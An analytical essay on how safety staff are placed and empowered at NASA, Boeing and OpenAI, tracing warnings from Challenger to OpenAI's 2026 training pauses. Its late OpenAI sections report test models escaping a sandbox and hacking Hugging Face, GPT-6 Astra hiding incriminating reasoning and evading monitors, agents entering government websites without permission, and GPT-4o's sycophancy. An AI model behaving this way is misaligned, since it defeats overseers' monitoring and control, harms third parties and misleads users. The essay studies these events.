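At Marshall the safety staff were an embedded unit. The director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the Shuttle hardware the unit checked. Most safety groups at the Kennedy Space Center reported to the managers who prepared the Shuttle for launch. At headquarters the chief engineer was responsible for safety across NASA and had a staff of 20. Two of them worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth.

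Better placement of safety staff would not have solved every problem. In the first nine Shuttle flights, inspectors found one damaged O-ring in the joints between booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, more than half the missions had damage or leaks there. Marshall's quality director admitted that the trend "jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data, but nobody had done so. In 1983 NASA had also stopped requiring project managers to report flight safety problems to the programme manager's office. The director of safety at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, whose office was already separate from engineering, had submitted that change to streamline the paperwork.

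Aldrich also missed a warning in the budget, because Marshall arranged the funding directly with headquarters when it bought new booster casings to test the joints in 1985. He told the commission that he would have known something was wrong if the budget had come through his office.

### The reform of 1986

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The office would have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, have enough staff, and be independent of the programmes.

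NASA set up the office in July 1986. According to NASA, it also moved the quality staff at Marshall and Kennedy out of the engineering organisations and gave each centre a safety director who reported to the centre's director. It planned to expand the safety workforce by about 24 percent in 1987 and expected it to grow by about another 35 percent in 1988. It also started a confidential channel for people who thought the usual ones were too slow.

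These changes did not give the new office control of the safety staff at the centres, who worked for the centre directors and were funded mostly by the programmes they monitored. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation and suggested funding safety work centrally, which NASA did not do. A review in 1999 again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough, and a task force in 2002 noted that the organisation could not halt a critical part of a mission.

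*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that deals with NASA as an organisation, found that by 2003 the Shuttle programme could decide how much safety work to "buy" from a centre. It also found that one division chief at Johnson represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety at the same time, so he reviewed his own activities before each launch.

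### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Ground cameras had not shown the damage clearly, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

Bob Page, who led the group that reviewed launch photography, made one request. He took it to Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy who had the security clearance and knew the procedure, and Hale agreed to pursue it (NASA, 2013). A second request came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers estimating the damage. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, sent it to Paul Shack, a manager under Johnson's director of engineering.

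According to a log in Houston, on 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, and two other managers saw no need for pictures. The Debris Assessment Team took this as the answer to its own request, although the managers were partly responding to Hale's. A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the pictures it needed to judge the damage. Lund had faced a similar demand for proof in 1986.

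Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a flight operations representative offered to pursue the request through another channel, and Rocha declined because the programme's managers would still have had to support it. A flight director asked anyway, got the same answer and declared it "a dead issue".

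On 24 January the engineers on the Debris Assessment Team presented their analysis for 40 minutes in a room so full that people stood along the walls. The Mission Management Team heard a three-minute version. Safety staff belonged to both teams and to the group that received the 40-minute briefing, but they were largely silent in all three groups. Columbia broke up on 1 February while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts.

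The managers' emails show that they knew foam could destroy a Shuttle and were asking whether this piece had hit hard enough to do so. Ham called the reasoning that had allowed flights to continue after an earlier foam strike "lousy". But foam had hit the Shuttle so often without disaster that managers treated the damage as something to repair after landing. They had also persuaded themselves, without studying the question, that nothing could be done in orbit.

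Rocha's case suggests that a separate reporting line is not enough. His request went up through the engineering directorate rather than the Shuttle programme, but this helped him little because only the programme's managers could approve the pictures. The investigators thought the most compelling reason for the poor communication was the lack of a direct connection between his team and the Mission Management Team, and more distance would have made communication worse.

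### What the second accident says about the first reform

Before the Columbia accident, NASA had given independence to its head of safety but much less of it to the safety staff who worked on the Shuttle. The Rogers Commission had asked for a new reporting line, authority and staff. NASA created the reporting line and added some staff, but granted hardly any authority. The accident is therefore good evidence that safety staff can stay silent even when a senior safety executive reports directly to the top. It does not show what would have happened if headquarters had paid those staff and could have stopped a flight.

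A second accident also does not prove that the reform achieved nothing. NASA lost a Shuttle on the programme's 25th flight, then flew 87 missions safely before losing another. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been (24/25)⁸⁷, or about 3 percent, which suggests a large improvement. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating the earlier risk. If the risk was 1 in 60 throughout, NASA had about a 34 percent chance of losing a Shuttle within its first 25 flights and about a 23 percent chance of completing 87 safe flights in a row, so neither would be remarkable. Even if flying did become safer, the redesigned booster joint could explain the improvement without any contribution from the safety office.

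Between the accidents, the Shuttle programme's budget also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade, NASA handed much of its safety oversight to contractors, and a fixed date for delivering part of the International Space Station put pressure on the schedule. An independent safety office might have resisted some of these pressures, but it would have had to oppose people who controlled its funding.

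### What the Columbia investigators wanted instead

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave these organisational causes as much weight as the foam. To address them, it recommended two changes. The first was an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the Shuttle's technical requirements and would be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The second was to give the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct authority over all the Shuttle's safety staff.

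The technical authority stopped project managers from waiving safety constraints on their own, which moving the safety staff would not have done. Before Challenger, Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew that the constraint existed. Under the new scheme, a project manager would have had to ask for the waiver from someone who gained nothing from an on-time launch. Managers would also have lost the power to reclassify a foam strike as routine.

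The model came largely from the US Navy. Its nuclear propulsion programme had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many colleagues. The investigators also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently verifies Air Force launches. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. These comparisons suggest that independent oversight improves safety, but the investigators chose organisations already known for safety. Commercial and Air Force rockets may also differ in ways unrelated to who checks them, and the Navy's record may reflect its intensive training and habit of seeking out dissent as well as its separate technical authority.

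NASA's own follow-up did not settle whether moving safety staff out of the programme line worked. In a status report carried by SpaceRef, reviewers of the return to flight praised the workforce but thought leadership failures had made the effort slower and more expensive than necessary. The Shuttle flew 22 more missions without a loss before it retired in 2011, but even at a risk of 1 in 60 per flight, the chance of such a run was about 69 percent.

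### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Until then, Boeing's engineers had reported mainly to the managers of their aircraft programmes, with a weaker reporting line to the chief engineer.

Some of these engineers also acted for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees' salaries. The US House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (September 2020) described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

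In August 2019 Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee. The next month the board recommended that all the company's engineers report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. A new product safety organisation would also report to the chief engineer and have a line to the committee. Boeing adopted the plan. It went further than NASA's 1986 reform because it changed the reporting line of the engineers, not just that of the executive in charge of safety staff. But the chief executive was still also responsible for meeting the programmes' delivery dates.

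Congress required an outside review, and the FAA convened a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024. The panel found a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety, and staff who were unsure how the company's reporting channels worked. Boeing had also reorganised the management of the employees who act for the FAA. The panel judged that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and the ranking of staff for furlough. An engineer who no longer reported to the manager of a late aircraft might still have reason to worry that refusing to sign would affect their salary or furlough ranking.

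The panel had begun work before 5 January 2024, when a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, not the panel, investigated the accident, and in June 2025 it blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. The workers had opened the plug for a repair without recording it, then closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. The accident resulted from faulty factory work, not from managers suppressing engineers' warnings, so it is weak evidence against the 2019 change.

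In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit that acts for the FAA to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The alleged pressure came from outside the unit, four years after the reorganisation. Later that month the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some of its new aircraft in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued the others.

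## OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: separate safety teams and a board committee

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set up a board safety committee in May 2024. Eleven days earlier, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of one of its safety teams, publicly complained that the company was putting new products ahead of safety. OpenAI already had several teams studying the dangers of its AI models and a written policy on how much risk it would accept. By the end of 2025 the board committee could halt a release, but most of the people who had led the safety teams had left or taken other jobs.

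### Five teams

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Leike, the head of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Sutskever also sat on OpenAI's board, so the team started with an unusually senior advocate.

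Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, set up the Preparedness team the same year. It tested whether new models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems, which was to help Preparedness monitor how people misused OpenAI's models. Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness. According to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024), it advised on how well OpenAI and the world could handle increasingly powerful AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person.)

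In September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new team, Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team was meant to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team had seven members when OpenAI broke it up in early 2026.

OpenAI published these leaders' names but said little about whom they reported to. According to Fortune (2024), Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. The teams resembled central units because they served the whole company rather than one product, but their disputes went to executives who were also responsible for building and launching models.

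### The promised computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the processing power that AI researchers need to run large experiments. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. Leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

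Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, elsewhere in the company.

How badly OpenAI fell short depends on how one reads the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, then by the time the team closed about ten months later, it should have received roughly 17 units on the most generous reading, 4 if OpenAI spread the 20 units evenly, and 1 if most of them were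 to come at the end. Because there was no yearly schedule, nobody could prove that OpenAI had broken the promise until the four years were up.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In July 2024 a group of senators wrote to ask how the company was meeting its public safety commitments (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise, NDTV reported, and Altman described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had said that many teams would contribute, which partly supports his description. But it had dedicated the compute to controlling superintelligent AI and described its work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT as separate. Under Altman's description, that work would count towards the 20 percent.

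Altman first agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do", according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. He and Greg Brockman, the president, then said that it was fine if safety work delayed releases, and that they wanted to learn mainly by testing the models OpenAI was building rather than by developing theories about how to control future ones. The refusals may therefore reflect a disagreement about which research was useful, as well as a preference for products.

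Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman and the staff revolted until he came back. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. A sixth source said that the shortages had begun well before then. If the five are right, the team lost much of its influence even though its reporting line stayed the same.

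Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was removing it. The agreement makes former employees' silence hard to interpret. It could also have discouraged warnings from current staff who expected to leave one day.

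### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

Warnings about a dangerous new model are supposed to go through the Preparedness Framework, a written policy that bases a model's required safeguards on how dangerous its capabilities are. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Preparedness team rated each model, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act without human help. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

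The team was to send a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, which was made up of staff from across the company. The group assessed the evidence, and its chair sent the case and suggested next steps to leadership, with a copy to the board. The chief executive or a designee made the decision. The board could reverse that decision or order a different one.

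The advisory group had no authority to block decisions. OpenAI stated that leadership could decide without the group, so the group could not "filibuster". Leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, and membership rotated yearly.

OpenAI illustrated the process with two hypothetical cases. In one, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops developing the model until it has adequate safeguards. In the other, leadership also accepts the group's recommendation, so neither case shows what would happen if the chief executive rejected a warning.

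The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept the same chain of decision-making but changed the tests. Staff now report on what a model can do, and the advisory group judges whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold. For example, a model reaches High for biological and chemical risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training in creating a known threat. Staff then write a second report on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee still makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk, and the board can still reverse that decision.

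These thresholds leave OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive makes the final decision within management on whether they do. Credit Suisse's limits on Archegos had a similar weakness. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

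Under the 2025 version, the board receives less information automatically. In the 2023 version, the Preparedness team was to send its monthly report straight to the directors, who would also receive documents about decisions without asking. This was close to having the team report to the board. The 2025 version drops both provisions and instead lets the board's safety committee review decisions and demand information from leadership. It also drops a promise to consult the board about who joins the advisory group.

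Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased with the update but accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. The 2025 version mentions such training mainly for models that OpenAI plans to let others download.

### The people who gave the warnings

When OpenAI published the April 2025 version, the Preparedness team had no head. The company had moved Madry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, less than a week before the senators sent their letter (CNBC, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). Altman said Madry was working on a very important research project, and a spokesperson said he would have a bigger role in the research organisation (Reuters, *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, 2024). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and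 Weng took over the team, and Weng left OpenAI in November 2024.

Candela stepped down in about March 2025. Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter about AI, noticed when Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework. By then, OpenAI had spread the Preparedness team's work across several teams and put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months.

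Spreading the work out may have brought the testers closer to the people who build the models, which Medina would have liked, but it left Agarwal, a leadership appointee, to decide which safeguards each model needed. The rapid turnover is also a concern, because Preparedness had two heads in less than two years and then none. The US Navy's nuclear programme keeps its director for much longer. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. That is one anonymous opinion, and none of these accounts describes a particular warning that failed because Madry or Candela had moved.

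OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left in October 2024. The team's economic researchers went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Quartz, and the rest joined other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. But he also said he was leaving because he had achieved what he set out to do at OpenAI, thought his research would have more impact outside, wanted to be less biased, and faced limits on what he could publish.

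His departure is weaker evidence of ignored warnings than Leike's, because he did not say leadership had refused him anything comparable to the compute. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute his view that the company was unready. If he was right, they had accepted the warning, but the team that gave it was still disbanded.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, estimated in August 2024 that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He told Fortune (2024) that people seemed to be giving up individually rather than leaving together. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his count depends on whose work is considered AGI safety. Fewer complaints after the departures would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had become more careful, because the staff who objected most strongly may have left.

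### The board's committee

The Safety and Security Committee began with little independence. OpenAI (2024) announced that Bret Taylor would chair it and lead it with three other directors, including Altman. Five employees also belonged to it, including Madry, Weng and Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. The chief executive and his staff were therefore six of the nine members. The committee was meant to examine the company's safety practices, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

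In September 2024, after a 90-day review, Sam Altman left the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. An OpenAI spokesperson later declined to tell Obsolete why. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who had joined the board that August, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

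Removing the employees made the committee more independent but took away members who knew the models first-hand. Under the new arrangement, leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for each major release, so the committee often hears about a model from the people who want to launch it. OpenAI also promised regular contact between the committee and the safety teams. If that contact happens without executives present, it could make up for the loss of the Preparedness team's monthly report to the board.

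The 2025 restructuring made the committee's powers harder to remove. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business since the company first took investors. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have objected, both obtained conditions before the change.

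Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

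OpenAI maintained that the committee already had the right of approval in practice, so the restructuring may have protected that right more than it added to the committee's power. The protection is limited. California gets notice of a change to the committee's authority but cannot veto it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board. The committee's other members could therefore mostly be directors of the company whose launches they review.

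This is still much more stop authority than NASA's safety office had after 1986. It is less clear how the committee uses it. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI released and whose safety tests the committee reviewed. Neither that announcement nor the attorneys general's terms mention a launch that the committee delayed. A committee can influence a launch without stopping it, for instance if staff fix a problem because they expect directors to ask about it, but outsiders would rarely find out.

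### The GPT-4o update

One warning at OpenAI is unusually well documented because the company publicly explained why it had released a model update despite the warning. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing the new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. This version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy can be dangerous when people ask a chatbot for personal advice, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

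OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the company's checks before the launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with the model, in what it informally called "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off.

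Those in charge of the launch weighed this unease against the good test results and went ahead, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update had reached everyone, they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers. OpenAI thinks the update became sycophantic partly because the company had started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test was particularly unsuited to catching this problem because it also relied on what users liked, so it was likely to favour sycophantic answers too.

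The testers voiced their concerns, unlike Nokia's software managers, and no middle manager seems to have blocked those concerns. OpenAI does not say whom the testers reported to, but a more senior boss would have received the same vague message. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Like Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch, they had expert concerns but no numbers to support them. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but its pre-launch checks did not include their work.

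The formal safety process probably offered little help. The Preparedness Framework covers catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, and OpenAI's other tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Leadership briefs the board's committee on major releases, but OpenAI considered this update too minor to announce prominently. The company's review mentions neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group.

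OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the testers' warning, but it changed its rules after the failure. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch checks and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B tests looked good.

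That promise addresses the testers' main difficulty, that they could not prove their point. But OpenAI did not say who would decide when an impression was serious enough to stop a launch, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If testers are uneasy about most updates, the new rule will be hard to keep.

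## OpenAI in 2026: safety staff moved into research, and the training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams into the research organisation, which builds its models. The move made the teams less like central units and more like embedded ones. In August the company announced that it had paused some training because of safety concerns, which it had never done before. In late September it withheld a model it had planned to launch in October.

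OpenAI could have paused training whoever its safety staff reported to. That summer it had a serious security incident, a model that might have crossed one of its written thresholds, and a great deal of attention from politicians and the press. Any of these could have stopped the training, so the pauses are uncertain support for the view that risk staff should work close to the projects they assess.

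### Safety under the research chief

OpenAI's first change of the year, disbanding the Mission Alignment team in February, had little to do with launch decisions. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes the company describing the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission, so managers probably did not rely on it for warnings about particular models. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, assigned to study how the world would change in response to AI. He resigned in July.

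In February OpenAI also seemed to be strengthening its Preparedness team. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic to lead the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The larger change came in July, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, WIRED reported. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary on the change.

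Heidecke's work had included the tests for dangerous capabilities, so the new reporting line applied to the people most likely to find something wrong with the next model, as well as to those doing long-term research.

Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He added in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. This strengthens his case, because a team that sees each model only at the end has little time to test it and no chance to influence its training. Medina made a similar argument to intelligence analysts.

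But safety staff may also need to object to the pace of training and release, and they would now be objecting to the executives who set much of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports critics' view that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Jain's position is a little like Dana's when she reports to the head of the pump project, except that Glaese's own job includes safety.

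The Next Web also reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, though it gives no date for the first. If that is right, the July move was a smaller change than it seemed, and it is harder to compare the company before and after it.

### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for the risks it covered, such as biological and cyber risks, to senior staff in existing teams. According to the newspaper, OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and it came while the company was preparing to go public and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was telling staff to cut back on "side quests".

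OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson told Engadget that the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget apologised for its earlier article and added that, as it understood it, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web noted that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

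Both sides describe separate leaders for separate subjects, and nobody disputes that Scandinaro had moved after about five months to study AI systems that improve themselves. Whether the remaining group still counts as a team matters less than who sets its leaders' pay and hears their findings first. If the cyber leader reports to the head of a group that builds models, the work has become fully embedded. If the leader reports to Jain, as OpenAI maintains, there is still a chain of safety managers, but it joins the research chain at Glaese.

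The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that dividing the work puts the analysis next to the engineering. But it also argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain does. She would also have to hire staff, run the safety systems and explain the results to the public, whereas a head of Preparedness had only the catastrophic risks to think about.

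Several people who knew the old system had left by then. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group the year before and left in July. Axios also cites a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation. The new arrangements were only weeks old, and partly unfinished, when OpenAI had to make some of the most consequential safety decisions in its history.

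### The August pause

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI first stopped all jobs on its research computing clusters in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and allowed some to resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

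OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the finding to internal tests over the previous few days and "expert assessments", and says OpenAI reached the conclusion the night before. OpenAI acted much faster than Credit Suisse's committee had with Archegos. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions.

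OpenAI did not name the experts, the staff who ran the tests or the person who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the evidence and the chief executive or a designee should have decided. That may be what happened, but the announcement mentions neither the group nor the board's safety committee. The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision.

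Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs and looked for more evidence that the models would behave. Many jobs involving Astra also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

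The slowdown delayed OpenAI's work and also cost it money. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needed roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent of its computing power that OpenAI promised to Superalignment in 2023. Training plans and budgets both changed, so somebody's warning had plainly worked by the test of uptake.

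The new monitoring also came with a rule for pausing a model's activity. Automated detectors check the activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If these find that the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

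OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a training run. Before the Challenger launch and while Columbia was in orbit, engineers had to prove danger to managers who assumed that all was well. The rule also gives safety staff something close to stop authority over a run, although they share it with the research team, whose run it may be. OpenAI does not explain what happens when the teams disagree, or who can overrule a pause. The rule applies only when the detectors flag something, so a staff member's unease about a model does not trigger it.

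### Releasing Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be at the Critical level. By then OpenAI had concluded that it was. Selected organisations got the model first, paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

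The warning delayed Astra and changed the terms of its release but did not prevent it. The framework allows a release after such a warning if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tighter isolation of the model, stronger resistance to users who try to get around its restrictions, and a behaviour test the model had to pass before staff could use it internally. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

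According to the same document, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This matters because reading the chain of thought was an important part of the monitoring OpenAI expanded in August, one of the safeguards meant to make further training safe.

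OpenAI went ahead because the evasion appeared mostly in tests that prompted it, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on tests of behaviour, and a model that is good at hiding misconduct would also do well on some of them. The overview does not state who accepted the remaining risk. It does show that staff inside the research organisation found an awkward result and that the company published it, a better outcome than Nokia's usability testers achieved.

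### GPT-6.1 Astra

In the week before 28 September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. It had disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without permission. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

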